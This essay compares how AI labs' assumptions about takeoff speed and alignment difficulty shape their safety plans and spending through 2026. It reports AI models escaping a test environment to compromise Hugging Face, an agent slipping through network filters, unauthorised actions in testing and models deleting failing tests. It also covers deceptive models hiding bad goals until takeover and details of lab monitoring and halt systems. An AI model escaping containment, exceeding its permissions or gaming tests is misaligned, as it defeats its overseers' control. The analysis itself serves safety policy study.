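Shah and colleagues leave some dangers for later, including AI that edits its own internal parameters and the unknown abilities of superintelligence. They expect aligned AI systems to help align their successors. Control can't replace alignment for this work, because monitoring might stop a misaligned model from doing serious damage but wouldn't make it do its best work on aligning the next one. People may also find it hard to tell whether the model's research is good.

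Shah told 80,000 Hours that the team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. For example, Shah's median estimate was that chain-of-thought monitoring would remain useful for another four years, so the team was already considering what should follow it. If Google DeepMind were unprepared for what was coming, it might slow down, pause, or turn to governments. Shah thought it would be hubris to claim that anyone had already identified every problem with superintelligence. That seems reasonable, but planning in years fits poorly with a theory that sets no limit on progress per year. Five years is a long time at the recent pace, but if progress accelerated, they could bring many more generations of models than anyone had planned for.

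### Anthropic's 2023 cases: how hard is safety?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) instead divided possible futures by how difficult it would be to make advanced AI safe, and the company organised its plans around that question. The paper mentioned briefly that AI might make the transition especially fast by helping with AI research.

In the optimistic case, existing methods are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. Anthropic's safety work would then matter less, and the company might help policymakers with problems such as automation and shifts in international power.

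In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected its research to make the most difference in this case. The company could keep refining methods like Constitutional AI if the problem turned out to be moderately easy, but interpretability looked most promising if it was harder.

In the pessimistic case, nobody can make an AI system safe once it is broadly more capable than people. Anthropic would then try to prove that safety methods don't work and persuade the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous AI. If making such a system safe were nearly impossible, Anthropic might instead support a halt while researchers kept trying.

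Anthropic didn't know which of the three cases it was in, so it chose a portfolio of research that can be useful in all of them. Some of its researchers develop methods for making models safer, while others look for holes in those methods. In the optimistic case, the methods are probably more valuable. The harder the problem is, the more the company needs the people looking for holes, and if the problem is insoluble, the tests that the methods fail become the argument for stopping.

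The optimistic and pessimistic cases may look alike until very powerful systems exist, because a model that passes every test may be safe or may have learned to appear safe. Anthropic concluded in 2023 that it should act as if it might be in a pessimistic case until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. It nonetheless defended training frontier models, arguing that some of the most serious problems might arise only in models near human level, so researchers had to work with such models to study them. It acknowledged that safety-motivated research could also hasten the deployment of dangerous technology.

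### Anthropic's 2026 futures: how fast will AI improve?

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic's research institute published in June 2026, gives speed a much larger role than the company did three years earlier. It describes three futures.

In the slowest scenario, progress stalls while today's AI spreads. More computing power and data might not produce good research judgement, or chips and electricity might run short. Anthropic doubts this will happen, because every capability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. It expects large changes even if progress does stall. In the first weeks of a programme to secure important software, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and the main difficulty became fixing them quickly enough. But this scenario would give governments and societies the most time to adapt.

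Anthropic thinks we are probably heading for a future of compounding efficiency gains, in which AI does most of the work of developing AI while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Much of the company's evidence is internal, including the large share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes.

Human involvement would still limit the pace. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic cites, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other 5%, development could go at most 20 times as fast. If people did only 1%, the limit would be 100 times. Anthropic already faces a version of this problem, since people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

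In the fastest scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors, and the pace depends only on computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic considers this plausible but not inevitable. Judging by the arithmetic above, the change could be abrupt. A lab where people still do 1% of the work may look almost the same as one where they do none, but no human step limits the second lab's speed.

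Anthropic is least certain about alignment in this future. Well-aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't find any. Or the rare faults in today's models might grow more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control. Anthropic also fears that nobody will manage to build the tools needed to tell which is happening.

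Anthropic describes how the work would change in each future, though it doesn't offer a separate research plan for each. If progress stalls, society can concentrate on absorbing the AI it already has. If gains compound, researchers would work with AI to build systems that check whether its output can be trusted. If AI builds its successors, most human effort would go into oversight and verification. Because the two faster futures leave little time to prepare, Anthropic also wants the world to have the option of a slowdown or pause that developers could verify. It expects that it would take part if other leading developers did.

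### Why difficulty and speed are separate

Difficulty is about how much work it takes to make an AI system safe, and speed is about how much time there is to do it. Either can vary while the other stays the same, so Anthropic's two sets of futures combine into a larger one:

| Difficulty of safety | Years between major advances | Weeks between major advances |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods work, and the lab can spend more on misuse and social effects | Existing methods work, but the lab must apply and check them very quickly |
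| Intermediate | Human researchers can solve problems as they appear | A solvable problem may stay unsolved unless AI does much of the research or the lab slows down |
| Pessimistic | The lab has time to show that its methods fail and build support for stopping | Proof may come too late, so any agreement to stop has to exist beforehand |

A lab that plans only for how difficult the safety problem is may fund the right research but run out of time, for example by backing a method that needs ten years when dangerous systems are three years away.

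A lab that plans only for speed makes a different mistake. It automates its safety research, shortens its tests and prepares to react quickly, without asking whether more research would solve the problem. If the pessimistic case is true, a thousand times as much research might produce only more failed methods. Some of those might pass the lab's tests, which would be worse than having no method.

Google DeepMind's five assumptions are all about how capabilities will develop, and none of them implies that its safety methods will work. Shah's personal view, given in the 80,000 Hours interview, was that ordinary alignment methods would probably prevent a catastrophe, partly because many problems should become visible in advance and partly because Shah found the arguments that AI will turn hostile by default unconvincing. But Shah took little comfort from today's models behaving well, since people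 can still follow most of what they do. If Shah has underestimated the difficulty of alignment, the plan could fail even if all five assumptions hold.

### When months of progress pass in days

The main objection to the middle position is the one MIRI made to OpenAI, that people may be unable to handle a change even if they can predict it. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a commentary on the 2025 paper, accepts most of the paper's assumptions, at least for planning purposes, but calls continuity "scary as all hell".

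The commentary adds that an AI system's behaviour may change suddenly even when its capability doesn't. A system might get steadily better at breaking into computers and do nothing unusual until it is good enough to escape, with no jump in its test scores that week. The commentary accepts that Google should plan mainly for continuous progress, but also recommends a basic plan for a sudden leap. Someone at the company needs the authority to raise the alarm, and everyone needs to know what happens after that, because there will be strong pressure to carry on.

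Google DeepMind's answer is to measure progress by work done instead of days passed. If AI speeds up capability research, the lab can use the same AI to speed up safety research. A month of progress might then take a day, but safety researchers would also get a month's work done in that day. Shah told 80,000 Hours that this needs little preparation, because the two kinds of research are so similar. In both, researchers look at what goes wrong, predict a little way ahead and run experiments. In the paper, Shah and colleagues were more cautious, expecting AI to speed up both at similar rates in the near future but saying that it might later speed up capability research more, in which case safety would need more investment.

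Shah's answer is reasonable, but he made it conditional on the lab being willing to use computing power for safety. During an acceleration, that computing power would be exceptionally valuable for capability research, and a lab with competitors close behind would be under great pressure to use it there.

Some safety work also can't speed up just because AI research does. The 2025 paper describes iterative deployment as valuable because users collectively notice capabilities that a company has overlooked. If research ran 30 times as fast, three months of public use would cover seven and a half years of progress at the old pace. By the time users found a problem, the lab might have replaced the model many times. Governments face the same difficulty, and Shah doubted that AI would be as good at governance as at research, or that officials would be willing to use it. Shah named speeding up governance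 as one of two things to work on after a career change.

Shah also thought that progress this fast was unlikely to come all at once. The first AI systems able to automate AI research might cost more than human researchers, because they would make up for weaker judgement by exploring huge numbers of dead ends. Progress would then speed up in earnest only as the cost fell, over years instead of months. At the time of Shah's interview, in December 2025, even those first systems seemed perhaps a decade away. Six months later, Anthropic warned that AI capable of building its own successors could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Google DeepMind's answer is much easier to believe on Shah's schedule, because people would have time to check the automated safety research before they had to depend on it.

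They would need to check it, because a misaligned AI system could sabotage the research. Cotra told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that people have often used technology to solve problems that technology created, but that this case will be much harder. The founder of Resolution, a new safety research nonprofit, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that the leading companies' broadly similar plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. The founder expected a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If that is right, capability could rise smoothly past the human level while the evidence a lab had gathered from weaker models lost much of its value.

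## The sudden-jump view: solve the problem beforehand or do not build

If lessons from weaker models stop applying once AI passes the human level, a lab could have years of good results and still be unprepared. MIRI expects those lessons to stop applying. It wants researchers to work out how to make superintelligence safe before anyone builds it, and governments to stop anyone from building it in the meantime.

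### Why the first attempt has to succeed

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) starts from the claim that AI won't stay near the human level for long. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the best. Developers can also give an AI system ten times as many chips, which nobody can do for a human brain.

MIRI expects very capable systems to pursue goals stubbornly, because a long and difficult project requires working around obstacles, including people who try to correct the system or switch it off. This would matter less if developers could choose the system's goals, but training mostly shapes behaviour. MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to nourishing food and now leads them to junk food.

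While AI is too weak to overpower humanity, developers can find a bad goal in a system and try to fix it. A system strong enough to overpower humanity can prevent the fix. The first such system must therefore already have good goals, and nobody will have had a chance to test one with that much power. MIRI calls this getting it right on the "first critical try".

On this view, good results with weaker systems are poor evidence that stronger ones will be safe, because a system with bad goals has every reason to behave well until it can take over. In the forum discussion of *The Problem*, one participant compares cars with satellites. A crash-tested car is nearly identical to the cars on the road, but no laboratory fully reproduces the conditions of space. An AI system that can recognise a real opportunity to take over is even harder to test, like a satellite that runs different software in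 "test" and "launch" modes when engineers may test only the first.

MIRI also thinks people will misread the early warnings. The first models that try to deceive their testers will do it badly, so observers may conclude that the behaviour is harmless. If developers then train away the visible signs, they may produce a model that hides its deception better.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make much the same case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The alignment researcher Max Harms defends it in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, quoting a summary that likens the task to a new graduate building a flawless nuclear reactor on the first try. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon. That number is a judgement, and to hold it they must be very confident in each step of the argument.

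### What MIRI would pay for

A theory that predicted how a superintelligence would behave outside training could make up for some of the missing tests. MIRI says the field is nowhere near having one and could easily need several generations of researchers to develop it. Even a good theory would first be fully tested on a system able to take over.

MIRI has little faith in patching released products. Developers make today's chatbots behave by correcting them after they fail, which works only while people survive the failures. Human ratings also stop being a useful guide once people can't understand what a system proposes. Interpretability doesn't solve the problem either, because the same machinery that makes a system persistent and useful would also make it dangerous, so there is no separate faulty part to remove. MIRI also considers it unsound to use unaligned AI for alignment research.

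More money wouldn't necessarily help. MIRI doubts that a well-funded crash programme could recognise a working solution, because the people running it would have to pick out the few real experts from many others with strong incentives to oversell their ideas. They might also have to reject every early proposal, which is hard for an organisation under pressure to deliver.

The urgent task is therefore to stop development. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", a way to shut down frontier projects or ban them altogether. Governments would have to identify the developers, track the chips, confine advanced work to monitored sites and decide who can order a shutdown. The switch could appeal even to people who reject a ban, since it would also help with smaller accidents. The book goes further and proposes that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024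 without international monitoring. Harms values eight such chips at over $200,000. He argues that under a ban the world would forgo future gains but would not become poorer, because people could keep using the AI they have, though companies that have borrowed to build data centres would presumably disagree.

A lab that accepted all of this would stop training stronger models and would no longer be a frontier lab. If it accepted only part, it could still fund theory and help governments prepare to halt development.

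### From research to policy

MIRI was a technical research organisation for most of its history. In 2024 its Mission and Strategy Update said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* says the organisation made this change because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier development for a very long time. Its 2024 communications strategy stated the objective as "Shut it Down".

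MIRI made this change without a larger budget. According to its end-of-year update, it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. In the same update, MIRI wrote that it had already scaled back its alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy. Replying to a forum post by Roko (2024), a member of MIRI's communications team described a new Technical Governance Team and much less alignment research than before.

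MIRI still thinks the world needs the theory, but it moved to policy because it expects the labs to build superintelligence long before the theory is ready, and it sees a halt as the only way to get enough time. This reasoning assumes that the problem is very hard and that superintelligence is near, but not that it will arrive in a sudden jump.

### Safe Superintelligence: no products on the way

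Safe Superintelligence (SSI) also planned to release no weaker products, but it intends to build superintelligence, which MIRI wants nobody to build. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their founding statement, they called safe superintelligence "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map" (Fortune, 2024). The technology site OODA Loop reported that Sutskever told Bloomberg the company would do nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence.

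The founders gave commercial reasons. In ABC News's *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, they promise to avoid the distraction of "management overhead or product cycles" and to insulate safety work from short-term commercial pressures. A company might want that whether progress is sudden or gradual. It could also build and study a series of intermediate models without selling them. It would then not learn from millions of people using a model, which is a greater loss if progress is gradual.

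Sutskever later moved closer to gradual release. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw merit in staying out of the daily competition for customers, but said SSI might change its plan, either because timelines prove long or because it is valuable for the world to see powerful AI at work. He expected a gradual release even if the company went straight to superintelligence. SSI's plan is therefore mainly a way to avoid commercial pressure and doesn't assume a jump. MIRI's objection applies anyway, because a company with better incentives still gets only one attempt.

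### How much of the argument needs a jump

Several reviewers of the book thought its case depended on a sudden jump. In *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier argued that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people will have more than one attempt at the problem. Harms replied that the book's own scenario deliberately features AI that can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. He compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where experience with earlier spacecraft would be useful but there would still be only one chance.

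Yudkowsky makes the same point with a dragon. If the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of a day, its owners get more practice while it is young, but it still becomes strong enough to burn down the city. What they learned when it was small has to work on the adult dragon the first time.

Much of MIRI's case therefore still holds if takeoff is gradual. AI could still far exceed human ability, training could still fail to instil the intended goals, and nobody could undo a successful takeover. But a gradual takeoff gives people time to learn from AI that is close to the human level and to use it. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Paul Christiano, who agrees that the first critical try has to succeed but denies that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing. It also quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who hopes, like Google DeepMind, that each aligned system will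 help to align the next. A sudden jump would leave no time for that. If takeoff is gradual and alignment is very hard, there may be plenty of time, but an unnoticed early error could pass from one system to the next.

There are also arguments for a real jump. In the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky compares AI to a nuclear pile. As workers add material, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes rises smoothly, but once it passes one, the reaction grows exponentially instead of dying out. *Foom & Doom 1* gives a different reason that doesn't require recursive self-improvement. It proposes that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered, and that whoever finds it will need very little further research to reach superintelligence, with no weaker version deployed beforehand. Experience with today's language models would then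 be of limited use. The essay acknowledges that this is wildly different from how language models have developed. A funder who finds this scenario unlikely might still support work on it because so few others do.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, they found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both considered human extinction unacceptable and agreed about current technology, but they disagreed about how fast capability would arrive and whether people could recover from failures. A gradual takeoff would settle much of the dispute about speed but not the one about recovery.

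### Shlegeris on takeoff speed

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI control nonprofit Redwood Research, traces many of these disagreements with MIRI to takeoff speed. Although he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, he objects that *The Problem* leaves out a period of perhaps several years in which AI is roughly as capable as people. During that time, everyone could see that AI was a serious matter, and researchers could study such systems, control them and use them for safety research.

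His main argument concerns two thresholds: when AI starts to plot against people and when it could defeat them. If plotting starts much earlier, researchers can observe it in systems too weak to succeed and test remedies. If it starts much later, people will have extremely capable AI that isn't plotting and can help with what comes next. The danger arises when the two thresholds arrive close together. How close is too close depends on how fast AI improves, because a capability gap that takes five years to cross is far more useful than one that takes a week.

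Yudkowsky replies with an example in which two dozen things change between the systems that people can safely correct and the first system that could kill them. Researchers see early signs of twelve, think of six more and reproduce them on purpose, and miss the last six. If those six break a third of the solutions, everyone dies. If all 18 solutions have to hold, and each independently has a two-in-three chance of holding, the probability that they all do is (2/3)^18, or about 1 in 1,500.

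Another participant answered that solutions can back each other up, so one working monitor might be enough to stop the system. As with OpenAI's layers of safeguards, this helps much less if whatever gets past one monitor tends to get past the others. Shlegeris also asks why two dozen things should change at once, since machine learning doesn't normally behave that way. They might seem to change together if capability grew very fast in calendar time, but then the argument needs a fast takeoff after all.

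Yudkowsky's better reply is that models were already deleting tests they couldn't pass instead of fixing the code, and no lab halted development until the problem was solved. The chance to study weaker models helps only if researchers take it. Shlegeris agrees that companies will probably be much more reckless than his argument requires, and says he disputes only the claim that gradual progress leaves no room for useful experiments.

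A hypothetical ten-year pause, with AGI already available for research, separates the two disputes. Shlegeris thinks it could be enough, and understands Yudkowsky to think that humanity would still fail. Another participant suspected that Yudkowsky would see noticeably better odds but still bet on failure, partly because the labs aren't attempting the philosophical work he considers necessary. This example involves no sudden jump, so the remaining disagreement is about how hard alignment is and how well people would use the time. MIRI would need to win that disagreement to show that a few years' delay isn't enough.

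### The limits of experiment

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, challenges the idea that a takeoff would be fast if it depended on physical inventions. Luuk argues that superintelligence adds little when the remaining problems are easy, and that experiments hold it back when the problems are hard.

In Luuk's model, an agent tests one idea at a time. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)*r*. Suppose β is 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one. If 90% of ideas are useful, their chances are 0.99 and 0.91, so the superintelligent agent finds a useful idea only about 9% faster. If 1% are useful, it is about 8.3 times as fast. The advantage never exceeds nine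 times (0.9/0.1), however rare useful ideas become.

Luuk's simulations show the same pattern. With no useless ideas deliberately added, the superintelligent agent finished 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. With three useless ideas for every real one, it finished 7.5 times as fast, mostly because the ordinary agent slowed down. The superintelligent agent's time rose only from 12 steps to 13. When Luuk made each test take 100 times as long, to represent physical experiments, even an agent that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

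The ceiling follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. If an ordinary agent picks the best idea a tenth of the time, no agent can outdo it by more than a factor of ten, assuming that every agent has to run tests of the same length. MIRI had already disputed that assumption in *The Problem*. It accepts that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times as fast as ours wouldn't develop technology 10,000 times as fast, just as a faster car doesn't shorten the time spent in the shop. But testing space probes is expensive, so engineers run few tests, plan carefully and use cheap simulations. A superintelligence could treat every project that way, and could favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, on which experiments run faster.

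Luuk replies that reasoning still needs confirmation, citing the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. This is a good reason to doubt that a system could invent decisive new physical technology within days, but a weaker reason to feel safe. Luuk counts anything that takes months or years as slow, and a lab with only one year left would still have cause to worry.

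Luuk also grants that trial and error can be very fast in purely digital settings. Most AI research is digital, although its experiments need computing power. The dilemma therefore applies less to how quickly AI could improve itself than to how quickly it could turn that improvement into physical power. AI might not need to gain that power quickly, though. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story in which thousands of superhuman systems wait until an attack would succeed.

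Luuk would therefore spend on limiting what AI systems can know and do, through restricted access, independent approvals and physical keys for critical actions. In the digital simulations, compulsory authorisation delays cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8, but such delays work only if the system can't get around them. Luuk concedes that if every complex system contains a flaw that leads to decisive control, and a superintelligence is sure to find it, these restrictions are useless and alignment is the only defence.

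## Whether labs spend as their stated scenario implies

If a lab's assumptions about AGI drive its safety spending, its spending should change after its assumptions do. OpenAI and Anthropic both published a more urgent outlook in September 2026, and both moved people and computing power into safety work that year. But some of the largest moves came before September, within weeks of security incidents.

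### OpenAI's change of outlook

In 2025, OpenAI expected each system to resemble the one before it, and planned to learn from releasing it. *An Alien Mind*, an essay by the company's chief scientist dated 6 September (Pachocki, 2026), describes much faster progress. Based on internal results, Pachocki expects that the present speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". Over the next few years, capabilities would then grow at least as much with new systems as they have with recent ones, and the systems would increasingly drive their own development.

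Pachocki's essay describes the fast-continuous scenario, not the sudden-jump one. Pachocki attributes progress mainly to growing computing power and still wants researchers to build up the evidence for safety from one model to the next. The scenario differs from OpenAI's 2025 account mostly in leaving less time.

The priorities Pachocki describes in the essay also have implications for OpenAI's budget. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but puts recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research first because they are more urgent. OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment. Pachocki also thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

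OpenAI is therefore working towards what Pachocki warns about. According to the essay, OpenAI does so because it sees this research as the only way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki's best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. A lab's scenario is partly a forecast of its own behaviour, so it can't be treated as an outside cause of that behaviour.

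### What OpenAI paid for before the essay

OpenAI had already slowed down when Pachocki's essay appeared. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

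The two main reasons the company gave were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The company also mentioned rapid progress in its internal research, so the outlook Pachocki later published may already have influenced the decision.

OpenAI also monitored much more of its own research. It had concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, without covering every run in which a model used tools. The new rules covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model used tools, if the model was at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show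 that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than updating it). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported the figure as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high. Even if a cluster ran only monitored inference and the monitoring itself, 100 units of inference would need 20 units of monitoring, so monitoring would take 20 of 120 units, or a sixth. If monitored inference used 30% of a company's total compute, monitoring it would use 6%. OpenAI hasn't published what percentage of its compute goes to monitored inference, and it says the compute needed for monitoring varies a great deal between workloads.

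### What OpenAI paid for afterwards

The second pause came two weeks after the essay but, like the first, began with a breach. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October.

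The response was large given how little damage the agent seems to have done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a milder reaction to an earlier problem. When a model trained for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use, the company paused access to it, built new tests and monitoring from the failures, and then restored limited access. It presented the episode as a success for iterative deployment. Halting work on a whole class of models over one gap makes more sense for a lab that fears what the next model could do with a similar gap. But the September breach was also the second serious one in about two months, and that alone might have prompted a stronger reaction.

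OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, has the clearest link between outlook and practice. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run because, it says, AI has entered a "new era", a phrase that links to Pachocki's essay. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

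On the same day, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

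Under the gradual view, much of the learning happens after release, but most of this newer money goes toward protecting the training process before release. A lab would spend this way if it expected dangerous capabilities to appear first in its own research, although a lab that had just lost control of an agent in training might do the same without any theory of takeoff.

### Anthropic's two essays

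Anthropic's outlook changed in stages, so its record is harder to fit into a simple sequence. In June 2026 it already thought that compounding gains from AI-assisted research were the most likely future, but it saw no immediate need to pause as long as its guardrails held. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during testing.

According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic responded to those actions by pausing outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned safeguard and security work to researchers who normally do pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each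 team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, so the moves were temporary and may be weak evidence of Anthropic's long-term budget.

Amodei (2026) set out the new outlook on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that labs must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, a French introduction to the essay, attributes the change to the acceleration of AI-assisted AI research and to the Hugging Face incident. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents similar to the one in that incident could take over the whole internet.

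Puel adds that in January Amodei had considered a slowdown essentially impossible because authoritarian states would carry on. That obstacle still existed in September, but Amodei's estimates of the danger and the time available had changed. This is some evidence that beliefs about takeoff can alter a lab's policy even when its competitors remain.

The practical measures came eleven weeks later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said on 30 November it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. It had also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This let it put more people on security and monitoring, who found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

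The waiting period is better evidence of Anthropic's scenario than the training delay is. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8% if a new generation of models takes six months, but triples it if a generation takes one week. The rule would therefore have little effect in the gradual scenario. In a sudden jump it might come too late, since the first model subject to it could already be overwhelmingly powerful. It is most useful if takeoff is continuous and the gap between models may shrink to weeks.

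Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. If every model must wait before it helps develop the next, Anthropic's 14-day rule allows at most about 26 generations a year, compared with six under a 60-day rule and four under a 90-day one. A 14-day wait would prevent a runaway process that takes hours or days, but it would still permit far more generations a year than any lab has produced. Anthropic may lengthen the period later.

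The budget probably also depends on how difficult Amodei thinks safety is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, including how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Someone who holds that theory will pay for audits, monitoring and thousands of security fixes. MIRI, which also expects very powerful AI soon, would consider most of that money wasted.

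### Incidents, competition, investors and law

Set against the dates of the two September essays, the main changes fall in this order:

| Change | Timing | Nearest known trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning and widens monitoring | Before Pachocki's essay | Hugging Face breach and tests of Astra |
| Anthropic pauses risky training and moves about 150 engineers | Before Amodei's first essay | Its own testing incidents |
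| OpenAI pauses training, evaluation and tool use | After Pachocki's essay | An agent reaches the internet |
| OpenAI asks for safety documentation before training continues | After Pachocki's essay | The essay itself, and probably the same breach |
| OpenAI describes offline training and the 35-second halt | After Pachocki's essay | Probably the September breach |
| Anthropic delays pretraining and adopts the 14-day wait | After Amodei's first essay | No incident, according to Amodei |

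Incidents explain the timing of the six changes better than the labs' outlooks on AGI do. They came shortly before three of the changes and probably contributed to two more. They also explain much of what the labs bought, since a company whose agents have broken out of a test environment will improve its test environments. The main exception is the 14-day wait, which no incident at Anthropic required and which addresses a feedback loop that isn't yet out of control.

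However, an essay's publication date doesn't reliably show when its author changed their mind. Pachocki relied on internal results that OpenAI must have had before September, and Amodei wrote that he became convinced over several months. Incidents can also change an outlook, as the Hugging Face breach did for Amodei. A lab may act when an incident occurs but choose how far to go based on its scenario, in which case the dates alone can't separate the effects of the two.

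Competition explains why the labs' response was limited better than it explains why they responded at all. Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the frontier companies had settled on the milder word "pacing". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. Sam Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs. When one lab pauses, the next gives up less of its competitive position by pausing too, which may be part of the reason the two companies acted so close together.

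Investors might be expected to oppose delay. A Reuters report in The Straits Times took the gap between the 14-day wait and Amodei's 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure to keep releasing models. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had briefly fallen below their offer price. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Investor pressure could explain why the wait was short, but could hardly explain why there was one at all, unless the company thought a reputation for caution would help sell shares.

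OpenAI had another commercial reason to slow some of its work. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier. A company with such a shortage gives up less by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve paying customers. There is no direct evidence that the shortage influenced either pause, and moving research workloads to more secure systems was expensive. Siddiqui also mentions resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Staff who expect a fast takeoff can change a lab's policy by threatening to leave, even if its executives don't share their view.

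Legal requirements explain the labs' safety paperwork better than they explain the pauses. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies power to check their claims. Months before the incidents, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said that some internal practices went further than the law required. In Britain, the AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help develop standards and is not trying to impose requirements.

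The prospect of future law may matter more. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Three weeks earlier, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) had committed the company to seeking mandatory national safety rules. In any takeoff scenario, a lab that expects regulation has reason to adopt measures it could accept as law and then recommend them to lawmakers.

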